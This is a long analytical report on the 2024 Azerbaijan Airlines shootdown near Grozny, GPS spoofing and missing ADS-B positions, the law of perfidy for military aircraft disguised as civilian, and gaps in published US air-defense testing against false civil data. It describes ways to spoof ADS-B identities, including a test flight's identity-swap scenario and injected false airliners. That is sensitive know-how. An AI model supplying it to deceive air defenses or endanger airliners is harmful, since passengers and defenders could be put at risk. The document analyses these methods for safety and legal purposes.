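| 05:13 | ADS-B messages return, without a position |
| 05:13:31 | The cockpit recorder picks up a loud noise, and the controls fail within seconds |
| 05:13:56 | The recorder picks up a second noise |
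| 05:21:42 | Grozny's controllers learn of a military order affecting the airspace |
| 05:42:40 | The crew confirms that it will fly to Aktau |
| 06:07 | ADS-B messages give a valid position again, over the Caspian |
| 06:27:58 | The aircraft hits the ground about 5 km from the runway |

Spoofing probably caused the false positions. At 04:37:18, the flight recorder's clock jumped by 4 minutes and 32 seconds. Aircraft usually set their clocks by GPS, so a jump in both time and position within a minute suggests a common cause. A terrain warning had sounded at 04:37:04, when the aircraft was at about 4,000 meters. Such warning systems compare the GPS position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position can set them off.

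The transponder could have been on during the long gaps, because the airliner was flying low around Grozny, at times only 500 meters up, where hills or the horizon could easily hide it from volunteers' receivers. Flightradar24 began receiving messages again when the airliner was climbing through 3,500 feet (about 1,070 meters), and these still contained the aircraft's address. The flight recorder shows that neither GPS receiver was picking up satellites one second before the first noise, so at that moment an ADS-B receiver in Grozny would have had no position for the flight rather than a false one.

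Flightradar24's machine translation of the preliminary report calls the noise at 05:13:31 a "sonic boom". Orda's *AZAL Plane Crash* translates it as a "sound impact", which does not imply that anything broke the sound barrier. Within 23 seconds of the noise, all three hydraulic systems had lost pressure. The rudder, elevators and ailerons stayed in neutral, and the pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two engines. They first reported a bird strike and a minute later a strong explosion at the rear. For at least 75 minutes they could not hold a steady altitude or speed.

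### How Flightradar24 reconstructed the missing path

Although the messages lacked a position, many gave the aircraft's heading and airspeed, which come from other instruments. Flightradar24 used these for dead reckoning, which works out a position from a known starting point, direction, speed and elapsed time.

Between 04:25 and 04:37, it worked forward from the last valid position. For the flight after the missile damage it had no reliable starting point, so it began with the valid position at 06:07 and worked backward:

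earlier position = later position − speed × time, in the direction of the heading

If the aircraft flew due east at 400 km/h for the last minute before 06:07, it was 6.7 km farther west at 06:06. Repeating this calculation minute by minute over 54 minutes of flight leads back to the area of Grozny.

The method's two main sources of error are wind and the type of airspeed used. Heading and airspeed describe movement relative to the air, so ignoring a steady 30 km/h wind would shift the earliest point of the path by 27 km. Flightradar24 also used indicated airspeed, which is lower than true airspeed in thin air, by about 14% at 3,000 meters. The altitude in the messages could be used to correct the difference. Because errors accumulate backward from 06:07, the path is most accurate near Aktau and least accurate where the missiles exploded. Flightradar24 had never tried this kind of analysis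 and called the result a probable path.

Dead reckoning cannot fill the gaps in the airliner's track between 04:40 and 05:13, when Flightradar24 had hardly any data. The best public evidence of its position during those minutes is what the Grozny tower told the crew.

### The official findings

The preliminary report describes the damage without assigning a cause. According to the Azerbaijani transport ministry's summary, given in Azernews' *Azerbaijan releases preliminary report on Embraer 190 crash near Aktau*, the aircraft was airworthy before the damage, and both engines ran until the crash. Investigators found many holes in the fuselage, especially near the tail, and pieces of metal in the wreckage that did not belong to the aircraft. They found no evidence of a bird strike.

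Flying's *Russia Admits to Azerbaijan Flight Shootdown* (2025) reports that President Vladimir Putin made the first Russian admission of responsibility on October 9, 2025. He said that Russian air defenses had been trying to hit Ukrainian drones and blamed a "technical malfunction", but did not explain what had malfunctioned. According to The Insider's *Moscow and Baku announce resolution of conflict over AZAL airliner shot down*, he added that two missiles had exploded several meters from the airliner.

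Kazakhstan issued an interim statement on the first anniversary of the crash. Its experts concluded that warhead fragments had presumably caused the damage, but they could not establish which weapon the fragments came from. They found no traces of explosives on the metal and no sign that the aircraft's oxygen cylinders had exploded. *Joint opinion of experts of Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Russia, and ICAO* (2025), published by the Azerbaijani state news agency AZERTAC, presents a shootdown as the joint conclusion of all the experts involved. The interim statement contains no such conclusion, although Putin had by then admitted the shootdown.

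Russia's Investigative Committee closed its criminal case in December 2025 without holding anyone accountable. In April 2026, the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement that included compensation but did not disclose the amount. Their joint statement attributes the crash to the unintended activation of a Russian air-defense system.

Kazakhstan does not appear to have published a final report by early December 2026. At the time of the interim statement, the commission was still trying to recover data from the aircraft's maintenance computer and analyzing the results of a completed examination of both GPS receivers' memory. A working group was studying how Russia and Azerbaijan had assessed the risks of flying near a conflict, including coordination between civil and military authorities. The GPS memory may show exactly when the receivers picked up false signals,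 but it cannot show what the missile crew saw. The interim statement does not mention any examination of the missile battery's recordings.

### Whether jamming caused the shooting

*38 Killed by GPS Jamming* (2026), a post by the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF), argues that GPS jamming was to blame. RNTF campaigns for backups to GPS, and its post endorses an argument by Ramsey Faragher, the director of the Royal Institute of Navigation. According to the post, the jamming disabled ADS-B, so the Russian forces could not identify the airliner as friendly and therefore fired.

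The records show that the airliner lost GPS and that its position disappeared from its ADS-B messages. The rest of the argument depends on three claims that have not been publicly documented: that the battery used ADS-B, that losing the position data changed the airliner's label, and that the label affected the decision to fire.

The most detailed discussion of the battery's equipment is Armada International's *Someone had Blundered*, by the defense analyst Thomas Withington. The weapon was reportedly a Pantsir-S1, a short-range system with missiles, a search radar and a fire-control radar. Withington reasons that its IFF interrogator should receive ADS-B easily because it works in a radio band that includes the ADS-B frequency. But that band runs from 300 MHz to 3 GHz, and a receiver built for one frequency in the band will not necessarily pick up another. The article also wrongly describes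 ADS-B as an answer to radar interrogation.

Withington also notes that Parol, the Russian IFF system, was said to be unable to receive civil transponder replies. If that is right and the battery had no ADS-B, every airliner approaching Grozny would have appeared unidentified to its crew, with or without jamming. The jamming could have affected identification at the battery only if somebody had given the crew ADS-B data, perhaps on a laptop showing a flight-tracking website. Withington suggests such a laptop as a cheap precaution but does not claim that the crew had one. If they did, ADS-B may have been their only automatic way to recognize an airliner, and losing it would have been serious.

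It is doubtful that the battery ever had a label identifying the airliner. The airliner's ADS-B position disappeared at 04:25, when the crew was still at 30,000 feet (9,100 meters) and about to descend. The airliner was probably well beyond the range of the Pantsir's search radar, which is about 50 km, so its ADS-B position would already have been missing when the radar first detected it. A command post with a longer-range radar could have identified the flight earlier and passed that identity to the battery, but no public evidence shows whether one did.

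Even without identification, the airliner would not have looked much like a typical attack drone. Just before the first explosion, it was climbing at 19 meters per second with an indicated airspeed of 225 knots (about 420 km/h), more than twice the cruising speed of a Shahed-136. A jet-powered drone could match that speed, but the airliner had also twice descended toward a civil runway and climbed away. The missile crew did not use this evidence, gave it little weight, or had too little time to consider it. Without recordings from the battery, nobody can say whether an ADS-B label would have changed the decision to fire.

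### What the control tower knew

Grozny's controllers could identify and locate the airliner for much of the time it had no GPS. At 04:49:12 they told the crew it was 18 km away, then 14 km 66 seconds later and 12 km after another 33 seconds. Both intervals give a closing speed of about 220 km/h, which is plausible for an airliner on approach. The crew was asking for these distances because it could not measure them itself, so the controllers must have had their own source, probably radar.

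The controllers also had an altitude for the airliner. At 05:09:36, one of them told the crew that the aircraft was at 330 meters, while the crew said 500. They may have been measuring height from different starting points. The weather reports for Grozny give an air pressure of 1025 hectopascals adjusted to sea level and 1005 at the airport. Near the ground, this 20-hectopascal difference corresponds to about 165 meters, so the crew may have been giving the aircraft's height above sea level and the controller its height above the runway. Because the tower had an altitude, it was probably receiving replies from the airliner's transponder.

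This tracking was not continuous, since the tower could not see the airliner at 05:02:24, but it shows that the flight could still be identified despite the jamming. The battery could have identified it through a telephone call with the tower or by listening to the tower's radio frequency, on which the flight crew gave its flight number and repeatedly reported the loss of GPS.

According to the Azerbaijani ministry, a coordinating controller passed the military's order to close the airspace to civil traffic to Grozny's controllers at 05:21:42, eight minutes after the missile damaged the aircraft. The code word for this order is "Kovyor", Russian for "carpet". The tower had therefore been guiding an airliner toward Grozny without knowing that the military wanted the airspace clear. The timing does not show when the military issued the order or why it took so long to reach the controllers.

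### The twenty minutes after the first approach

Jamming could also have contributed to the deaths by keeping the airliner from landing. Controllers at Grozny offered a GPS approach, which the crew could not fly. The crew asked for an approach using an NDB, an old type of radio beacon that indicates only its direction, and relied on the tower for distances and headings.

The crew broke off the first landing attempt because the aircraft was not stable enough, then told the tower that it had lost GPS and needed headings. Two minutes later, the tower offered the GPS approach, and the crew had to explain again that this was impossible. The first missile exploded 20 minutes after the first attempt, so the airliner would have been on the ground when the battery fired if that attempt had succeeded.

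This explanation does not depend on what equipment the battery had, and the radio calls document most of it, but it is uncertain whether the crew would have landed with GPS. Low cloud covered the sky at about 700 feet (210 meters), visibility was 3.6 km, and the Azerbaijani ministry attributes both failed approaches to the weather. A more accurate approach is most useful in such weather, so jamming and cloud may each have contributed. That would support the view that 38 people might have lived without the jamming, but not RNTF's claim that the jamming made the Russian forces mistake the airliner for an enemy.

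### Other explanations

Putin's explanation of a drone and a malfunction does not depend on ADS-B, but it does not explain why the missiles exploded so close to the airliner. The two noises were 25 seconds apart, and at 225 knots the airliner would have flown almost 3 km in that time. If a missile exploded within meters of it each time, the battery's guidance was probably following the airliner rather than a distant drone.

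A malfunction could still have caused the shootdown. The battery's computer might have been tracking a drone and then assigned the airliner's radar echoes to the drone's track, so the crew would have believed they were firing at the drone. Such an association error can happen even when every ADS-B message is correct. Nothing published shows that it happened here, and the official phrase "unintended activation" could also refer to an accidental launch.

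The battery's crew may also have fired deliberately at an aircraft they took for a drone. In July 2025, the Azerbaijani website Minval published a statement it had received anonymously, attributed to the battery's commander. The statement describes communication problems, fog that prevented the crew from identifying the aircraft by sight, and an order to fire from Russia's Defense Ministry. Russia has not confirmed that the statement is genuine. The weather reports and the late "Kovyor" message are consistent with parts of it, but both details were already public, so a forger could have included them.

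Poor coordination between soldiers and controllers has the best documentary support of these explanations, and it is compatible with any of the others. If a battery's crew had known an airliner was approaching, their equipment might still have malfunctioned, but they would have had a reason to wait or to move their fire away from the approach path.

### Three incidents in which the civil data were sound

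In the following incidents, the airliner was transmitting correct information, as far as anyone knows. They show that air defenses can fire at or near a properly identified airliner even when there is no GPS interference.

The American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on July 3, 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The Airbus A300 was transmitting a civil Mode 3 code and climbing along an air route, but a sailor reported a military code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the airliner had never sent that code. The sailor had probably left the interrogator set to the range of Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport, and received a reply from an aircraft there. Another sailor looked for the flight in a timetable and missed it. Some of the crew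 reported that the aircraft was descending, although the ship's own system had correctly recorded a climb. The cruiser, which was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 was also transmitting its correct identity when Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot it down near Tehran on January 8, 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Its crew had clearance to take off, and its ADS-B position was visible to the public. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and was expecting retaliation. Iran's civil aviation investigators reported that the missile unit had moved and not realigned its radar with north. This put its bearings off by more than 100 degrees, so the departing Boeing 737 seemed to be approaching from the southwest. The operator could not reach the command center and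 fired without permission. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, considered this account incomplete. If it is right, comparing the radar bearings with ADS-B positions would probably have revealed the fault, because the bearings of every airliner near Tehran would have been off by the same angle.

Danish soldiers fired 43 shots at the Borris military camp on the evening of September 28, 2025, while guarding Ukrainian trainees. A Widerøe Dash 8 was passing on its way to Billund, and its position was available from public flight tracking. Grimnes's *Dansk hærsjef innrømmer* (2026) reports that soldiers had seen what they reported as drones over the camp on earlier nights and had once fired nine shots at them. The army at first said that the shooting was at 20:20 local time, after the airliner had gone. sUAS News' *‘They just shot at a plane’* (2026) reports that the Danish broadcaster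 TV 2 then found a resident's message from 20:09 about soldiers shooting at a plane. In October 2026, the army changed the time to between 20:06 and 20:08, when the airliner was overhead. It still maintains that the soldiers fired in a different direction, probably at drones, according to B.T.'s *Forsvaret erkender forkert tidslinje i sag om skud ved passagerfly* (2026). It adds that the ammunition could reach a height of only 1,900 meters, while the airliner was at 2,100 meters and never closer than 2,700 meters to the soldiers. sUAS News gives the airliner's height as 2,800 meters, which is inconsistent with that minimum distance. No published account shows that the soldiers had flight-tracking data when they fired. If they mistook the airliner's lights for a drone, its correct ADS-B messages could have helped them only if they had a receiver or someone passed on the information.

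## The law on disguising a military aircraft as a civilian one

On September 2, 2025, a US military aircraft that reportedly looked civilian attacked a boat in the Caribbean, killing 11 people. The Trump administration said the boat was smuggling drugs. Lawyers disagree about whether the aircraft's appearance made the attack perfidy, the war crime of killing an enemy by pretending to have a legally protected status.

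### The boat strike of September 2025

The description of the aircraft comes from unnamed officials. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues write in the New York Times report *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* that it had no military markings, lacked the usual gray paint and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026), which reprints a Washington Post report, adds that it was a crewed Air Force plane and fired from an internal launch tube. One official said it already had its civilian paint before the operation. Its type is not public. Plane-spotters had posted pictures of a white Boeing 737 with a blue stripe and no military markings in the US Virgin Islands that month, but nobody has confirmed this was the same aircraft.

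Both newspapers reported that the transponder was sending a military identity. On the YILO4200 flights off Hainan, by contrast, a military drone transmitted civil addresses. An air-defense computer that received the American aircraft's signal would have had the right identity for it, but the people on the boat probably had no equipment to receive the signal. They apparently saw the plane, because the boat turned back toward Venezuela before the first missile hit.

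US Special Operations Command, which ran the operation, declined to comment on the aircraft. The Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, neither confirmed nor denied the paint scheme, but said that the military used "standard and nonstandard aircraft" and checked each one for compliance with the law of armed conflict. The White House called the strike "fully consistent" with that law in a statement in The New York Times (2026). According to *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026), the military later switched to recognizable military aircraft for the boat strikes, which were continuing on November 30, 2026, when one killed six people.

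### What makes a disguise perfidy

Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting an adversary to believe that they are entitled to protection under the law of armed conflict, or must grant it, with the intent to betray that belief. Feigning civilian status is one of the article's examples. The prohibition applies only if the perfidy results in death, injury or capture.

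Ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and false information about an army's strength or plans, are lawful. Unlike ruses, which rely on the enemy's errors of perception or judgment, perfidy exploits the enemy's willingness to obey the law. Disguising a bomber as an airliner relies on that willingness, because the disguise protects the bomber only if the defenders are trying not to shoot down airliners.

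The argument over the boat strike is mainly about intent. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, told Savage and colleagues that the strike was a war crime under armed-conflict standards if the paint had tricked the people on the boat into failing to flee or surrender. *Perfidious planes?* (2026), a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, argues that a misleading paint scheme is not enough without a specific intent to betray the victims' trust. According to the post, a crew posing as civilian would not have transmitted a military identity, and the people on the boat would not have turned it around if they had trusted the plane.

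Both points are weaker than they look. A signal the occupants did not receive could not have reassured or warned them, and smugglers may flee from any low-flying aircraft, even one they think is civilian. The post's best evidence is an earlier New York Times report, in which a source said the people on board had spotted a military aircraft.

Geoffrey Corn, formerly the US Army's senior adviser on the law of war, told The New York Times that the question was whether the military had a credible reason for using an unmarked plane other than to exploit its civilian appearance. The military may have used the plane simply because it was available, since it reportedly already had its civilian-style paint. The legal website Just Security adds that US forces had already located the boat and had little need to surprise it. The public evidence therefore does not establish the intent that perfidy requires.

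Just Security also suggests that the prohibition might not apply if the target was the boat and its cargo rather than the crew. This argument is harder to accept, because The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had approved killing the passengers as well as sinking the boat.

The perfidy rule applies only in an armed conflict, and most specialists reject the administration's claim that it is in one with drug cartels. The strike could still be unlawful if the rule does not apply. Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) calls the boat strikes extrajudicial executions, and Just Security considers this one a violation of the right to life whatever the plane looked like.

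### False codes, markings and states outside the Protocol

The most detailed rules for aircraft are in the *Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare* (2009), from Harvard's Program on Humanitarian Policy and Conflict Research (HPCR). The manual is a restatement of the law by an international group of experts, not a treaty. Rule 114 lists feigning civilian aircraft status as an example of perfidy. Rule 116 allows "false military codes" and other electronic deception, as long as they do not falsely signal surrender or include distress signals or protected codes.

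A bomber may therefore transmit a false military code. Rule 116 does not mention civil aircraft addresses, but using one to get close enough to kill would fall under Rule 114. Rule 115 is stricter about distress codes and forbids their improper use at all times, whether or not anyone is hurt. A drone that sent 7700, the emergency transponder code, to keep defenders from firing would break that rule.

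Another rule allows only military aircraft to carry out attacks. The manual defines these as aircraft that the armed forces operate, that carry military markings, and whose commander and crew are under military authority. A breach of this rule does not require proof of intent to deceive. According to Just Security, the boat strike might have broken the rule if there had been an armed conflict, although the manual's experts thought the rule did not apply to conflicts with non-state groups. The rule does little to prevent false radio identities, because a drone with an air force's insignia meets the marking requirement even while it transmits an airliner's address.

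China and Russia have joined Additional Protocol I, but the United States, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed, also forbids killing or wounding by perfidy, though it is less settled whether it forbids capture by perfidy. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* defines perfidy in almost the same words as the Protocol and lists "feigning civilian status and then attacking" as an example, according to Just Security. The manual's definition of military aircraft is looser and treats markings as customary but not always necessary.

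The United States has also charged a Guantánamo detainee with perfidy over the 2000 bombing of USS *Cole*, in which militants gave friendly waves as they brought a hidden bomb alongside the warship. The US government would therefore have difficulty arguing that the prohibition does not apply to conflicts with non-state groups.

### Four disguises under these rules

A military drone that uses an airliner's address to spy in peacetime does not commit perfidy, because there is no armed conflict and it does not attack anyone. The Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, requires civil aircraft, but not military ones, to carry nationality and registration marks. It does oblige governments to consider the safety of civil aircraft when they make rules for their military aircraft, and copying the address of an airliner flying nearby could conflict with that duty. In wartime, spying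 under a false identity is not perfidy unless the deception leads to someone's death, injury or capture. If the drone finds a target and a missile from elsewhere hits that target, a prosecutor would have to show that people died because of the disguise.

If the same drone fires and kills someone during an armed conflict, the attack is perfidy, provided that its operators used the civil address to make the defenders hold fire. But the operators might switch to a military address just before firing. *Perfidious planes?* cites the law professor Michael Schmitt for the view that an attacker who reveals its true status moments before an attack may avoid a finding of perfidy. By then, the drone would already have used the disguise to get within range, and the defenders would have almost no time to react.

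Perfidy by definition involves an adversary's belief, so the rule is also harder to apply to an automated defense. If a computer classes the drone as civil and no operator looks at the track, the attacker could argue that nobody was deceived. The better argument is that people programmed the computer to spare civil aircraft because the law requires it, and the attacker relied on that.

A bomber that flies close behind a real airliner with its transponder off does not identify itself as civil. If it flies so close that radar shows a single echo, it arguably feigns the airliner's status. Even if the defenders can see both aircraft, Rule 45 forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to shield military operations, whether or not anyone dies. The bomber remains a lawful target and the airliner remains protected. The defenders may not fire if the expected harm to the passengers would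 be excessive compared with the military advantage of stopping the bomber. That advantage is much greater if the bomber is about to attack a city than if it is flying home.

An injected airliner is the hardest of these to classify because there is no aircraft to disguise. Decoys and false electronic signals are normally lawful ruses, and an injected airliner that only wastes a crew's time kills no one. But the sender could place it on a cruise missile's path so that the crew mistakes the missile's radar echo for an airliner and holds fire, believing that the law requires it to. This deception fits the general definition of perfidy even though the civil aircraft does not exist. Outside the law of war, members of the International Telecommunication Union have agreed to prevent false identification signals, but they keep their freedom over military radio installations.

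### The defender's duties

A defender who suspects a disguise must still protect real airliners. Rule 40 of the manual requires all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft is a military objective before attacking it in the air. Relevant evidence includes identification codes, visual identification, replies to radio warnings, infrared and radar signatures, flight behavior and information from air traffic control. The precautions that are feasible depend on how soon the aircraft could attack. A crew with one minute cannot wait for a fighter to identify the aircraft visually, but it may have time for a radio call.

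The defender's government has to make some of these checks possible in advance. Under Rule 41, states that provide air traffic control ought to keep military commanders continuously informed of civil routes, flight plans and transponder codes. Without this information, an air-defense crew has fewer ways to recognize an airliner whose ADS-B position is missing.

Under Rule 59, a civilian airliner is presumed, in case of doubt, not to be contributing to military action. This helps an airliner that a defender has recognized but suspects of carrying soldiers. The presumption is less useful for an unidentified track, because the manual defines an airliner as an aircraft identifiable as civilian, and the defender doesn't know whether the track is civilian. The duty to verify matters more in that case. An airliner also keeps its protection if it enters a no-fly zone, for example after GNSS spoofing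 leads it off course.

Additional Protocol I contains a similar presumption for objects that normally have a civilian use. The U.S. Department of Defense long held in its manual that the law required no such presumption. It reversed this position in a 2023 revision, according to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*. When it announced the revision, the department said that commanders could still act quickly on "good-faith assessments" of the information they had. None of these rules gives a percentage of doubt above which firing is prohibited.

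Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention covers civil aircraft in peacetime. ICAO's member states adopted it in 1984, after the Soviet Union shot down the Korean airliner. States must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight or endanger the people on board when they intercept one. If an aircraft enters a state's airspace without permission, the state may order it to land. The article does not change states' rights under the United Nations Charter, including the right to self-defense.

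Article 3 *bis* protects an airliner even if its transponder is broken or its reported position is false, but not a drone that transmits an airliner's address. It contains no procedure for telling the two apart. In peacetime, states usually send a fighter to identify the aircraft by sight, and ICAO's *Doc 9433* gives guidance on intercepting civil aircraft safely.

### Whether tests should include illegal disguises

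A test planner could argue for leaving out disguised attackers because armed forces that obey the law will not use them. Test flights and missiles are expensive, and every trial of an illegal tactic replaces a trial of a lawful one. Tuning a system to catch drones with civil identities may also endanger airliners by making the system more likely to classify any aircraft with a civil identity as a threat. The prohibition of perfidy exists to prevent this loss of trust in civil identities.

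The argument for including them is stronger. Some disguises are legal, so an air defense will meet them even if every country obeys the rules. A drone may spy under a civil address in peacetime and could attack under it once a war begins. Enemies also break the law, and weapons testers normally try to imitate what an enemy could do. The law is a limited deterrent because Article 37 requires a death, injury or capture, so a disguise that fails may go unpunished. Geoffrey Corn, the former Army adviser, argues in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023) that the attempt should also be a crime.

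The defender's own obligations are another reason to test. Under Rule 46, the defender must take precautions even if the enemy fails to. A commander who uses transponder codes to verify targets needs to know how often those codes are wrong and what the system does when they are. A test can measure this without training the system to treat airliners as suspect, but only if it includes genuine airliners, some with corrupted positions, and counts every engagement of a genuine airliner as a failure. Otherwise a system could get a perfect score against disguised drones by ignoring civil identities.

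## What published air-defense tests say about false civil data

Six recent public test summaries for American air-defense systems do not mention civil air traffic at all, let alone false civil identities or airliners with corrupted positions. Five are entries in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), and the sixth is from the year before. They summarize operational tests, in which ordinary crews use a weapon on realistic missions. Each summary is a few pages long, and most findings about how well the systems stop attacks are in classified reports. The public record therefore does not show whether anyone has tested these systems against false civil data.

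### The Pentagon's test summaries

The 2025 report has no separate entry for Patriot, the encrypted Mode 5 IFF, or Forward Area Air Defense Command and Control, the Army system for which Northrop Grumman announced an AI battle manager. But Patriot appears in the entry on the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS), which connects Patriot radars and launchers with other Army equipment on one network.

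| System or test | Civil traffic | GNSS interference | False civil identity | Corrupted civil position | Hostile conditions mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBCS | No | No | No | No | Simulated threats; cyber and electronic warfare tests |
| Sentinel A4, a short- and medium-range radar | No | No | No | No | Cyber and electronic warfare tests, postponed |
| LTAMDS, the new radar for Patriot | No | No | No | No | Electronic attack and cyberattack |
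| IFPC Increment 2, an Army missile launcher | No | No | No | No | Cyberattack; electromagnetic interference recommended for later tests |
| Aegis, the Navy's shipboard system | No | No | No | No | Cyberattack, planned |
| Integrated Fires Test Campaign, 2023 | No | No | No | No | None in the live flying |

The table leaves out some of the 2025 report's air-defense entries, such as those on the Navy's E-2D radar aircraft and an Army laser for short-range defense. One of the omitted entries could mention false civil data.

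False ADS-B messages do not fit neatly into either electronic warfare or cyber testing. Electronic warfare tests typically jam a radar or a radio link, and cyber tests break into computers. A false ADS-B message arrives by radio without jamming anything, and it changes what a computer displays without a break-in. DOT&E reports that testers use cyber threats more often than electromagnetic ones. The closest match in the table is a combined cyber and electronic warfare test planned for IBCS with live aircraft, but the public entry does not list the attacks.

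Much of the air traffic in the Army's tests is simulated. DOT&E says testers of the Sentinel A4 need simulated air battles because they cannot reproduce such battles with real aircraft and threats. Any false airliners would probably be simulated too, and the Army has had repeated trouble with its simulations. Before using a simulation, testers have to accredit it, or formally accept it as accurate enough for a particular purpose.

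In 2023 the Army tested the LTAMDS radar for three days in simulation and four days with live flying. According to DOT&E's *Integrated Fires Test Campaign (IFTC)*, the results were inadequate for judging the radar's effectiveness because its simulation was immature and unaccredited. DOT&E's *Lower Tier Air and Missile Defense Sensor (LTAMDS)* reports that the simulation's accreditation was also not valid for a test in the second half of 2024, so that test did not show how well the radar works against ballistic missiles. In the 2024 test of the IFPC launcher, the software failed to simulate a missile's flight for most of the engagements. DOT&E's *Indirect Fire Protection Capability Increment 2 (IFPC Inc 2)* therefore bases its assessment of effectiveness on only two live firings. Simulation problems also delayed the IBCS test that began in June 2025 and forced the Army to plan a retest for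 early 2026.

The live tests also had gaps. DOT&E calls the 2023 flights "uncontested" and says the Army has too few fixed-wing aircraft for its radars to track. The first phase of the Sentinel A4 test, in early 2025, lacked production-standard radars and a realistic network. These shortages would make a thorough test with airliners difficult, but they do not show that testers ignored false civil data.

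Some of this equipment is going to places with civil air traffic before testing is complete. The Army sent IFPC prototypes to South Korea in fiscal 2025, a few months before spoofing corrupted the positions of airliners around Incheon. Two LTAMDS radars are due in Guam, which has an international airport, in fiscal 2027. DOT&E says the tests meant to support the Guam deployment do not cover cybersecurity or combined cyber and electronic warfare.

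The Navy tested Aegis in March 2025 aboard USS *Chosin*, a cruiser of the same class as USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655. *Chosin* tracked targets while sharing radar data with a destroyer. According to DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program*, the exercise exposed performance problems in both Aegis and the network, and mechanical and electrical trouble aboard the ship shortened the test. Details of the performance problems are not public. DOT&E openly reports poor reliability in Aegis but classifies its findings on effectiveness, which would presumably include any failure to recognize an airliner.

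### Patriot's errors in 2003

Public sources give more information about Patriot in the 2003 Iraq war than about its recent tests. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, and an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005.

The board found that Patriot's IFF had performed poorly. Training exercises had exposed this weakness before the war, but nobody had fixed it. The board also criticized Patriot units' poor links to the wider air picture and their largely automatic operating method, in which crews were taught to trust the software.

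Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose that a system mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for an enemy. Over 41,000 flights it would make about four such mistakes, nearly half as many as there were missiles to stop. A test with 100 friendly flights would probably miss the fault, because the chance of seeing no mistake at all is

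0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

A British military inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes on radar, using criteria too broad for the threat in Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. These errors involved friendly military aircraft with missing or unread identities, and neither review concerned false civil data. Britain, NATO and Israel announce some exercises and successful intercepts, but they publish no regular equivalent of DOT&E's annual report.

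### What testing policy requires

The January 2023 version of DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires realistic testing to give confidence that a weapon will work as expected against "adaptive adversaries" who use realistic countermeasures. Testing must also address failures that could lead to unintended engagements, and the directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the possible causes of failure. Some defensive weapons that engage targets automatically under an operator's supervision don't need the directive's special approval from senior officials, but they must still meet its testing requirements.

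Testers can meet this general duty to test against countermeasures by jamming a radar, flying decoys past it and trying to break into its computers, without transmitting any false civil data. The directive contains no scenario as specific as a drone approaching under the address of a scheduled airliner while several real airliners report positions 200 km from where they are. A policy covering every kind of autonomous weapon would not normally include one. Such a scenario would more naturally appear in the test plan for a particular system, and those plans are seldom public.

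In December 2024, the Pentagon issued DoD Instruction 5000.98 on operational testing in general and a companion manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Like the directive, both set general duties for a wide range of equipment. DOT&E reports that in fiscal 2025 it completed a report for the Senate Armed Services Committee on testing the survivability of AI systems, and another task for Congress on serious weaknesses in the protection of military radio and radar equipment against electronic attack.

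Testing policy may change again, because DOT&E announced in March 2026 that it would overhaul its policy, guidance and manuals to support faster weapons purchases. It wants to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractors' tests, development tests and operational tests, and to use data from weapons already in service. Data from units in South Korea or the Baltic could show how a system handles real airliners whose reported positions are corrupted. But service data alone would not show how it handles a disguised attacker, because most units will never meet one before a war.

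DOT&E can refuse to approve an inadequate test plan. In fiscal 2025 it refused one and approved 87, often with conditions. Common reasons for the conditions were that a plan covered too little of the operating environment or too few of the threats other than physical weapons. Either criticism could apply to an air-defense plan that omits civil traffic, but nothing public shows that DOT&E has criticized a plan for that omission.

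### False aircraft over the California desert

The US Air Force has flown a public test with false ADS-B identities, but the test did not include an air-defense system. In September 2019, Burfeind and colleagues at the Air Force Test Pilot School attached a transmitter pod to a T-38 jet trainer and made six flights in three days in and around R-2508, a large complex of military airspace in California. For the part of the test with false aircraft, they watched the results on commercial ADS-B receivers and two flight-tracking websites.

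In one scenario, the T-38 changed its identity in flight:

1. The T-38 reported its true position as ANDY 01. The pod also transmitted a false aircraft, BURNR 01, at another position.
2. The T-38 stopped reporting its own position, and the pod made ANDY 01 appear to fly away.
3. When the false BURNR 01 reached the T-38's real position, the T-38 began reporting that position as BURNR 01.

Each identity had its own call sign and 24-bit address. The team flew the scenario four times, and the false messages omitted the T-38's real position for between 93 and 300 seconds. The deception was more careful than the address changes off Hainan, because the old identity appeared to leave and the new one appeared to arrive.

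The website ADSBExchange still showed where the T-38 really was, because the jet's normal transponder was on and the site located it by multilateration. Flightradar24 showed only the false tracks. A radar would also have followed one continuous echo through the change of identity, and would have found no echo for the departing ANDY 01 or the approaching BURNR 01. The test could not show whether an air-defense computer would have kept the old label, accepted the new one or warned its operator.

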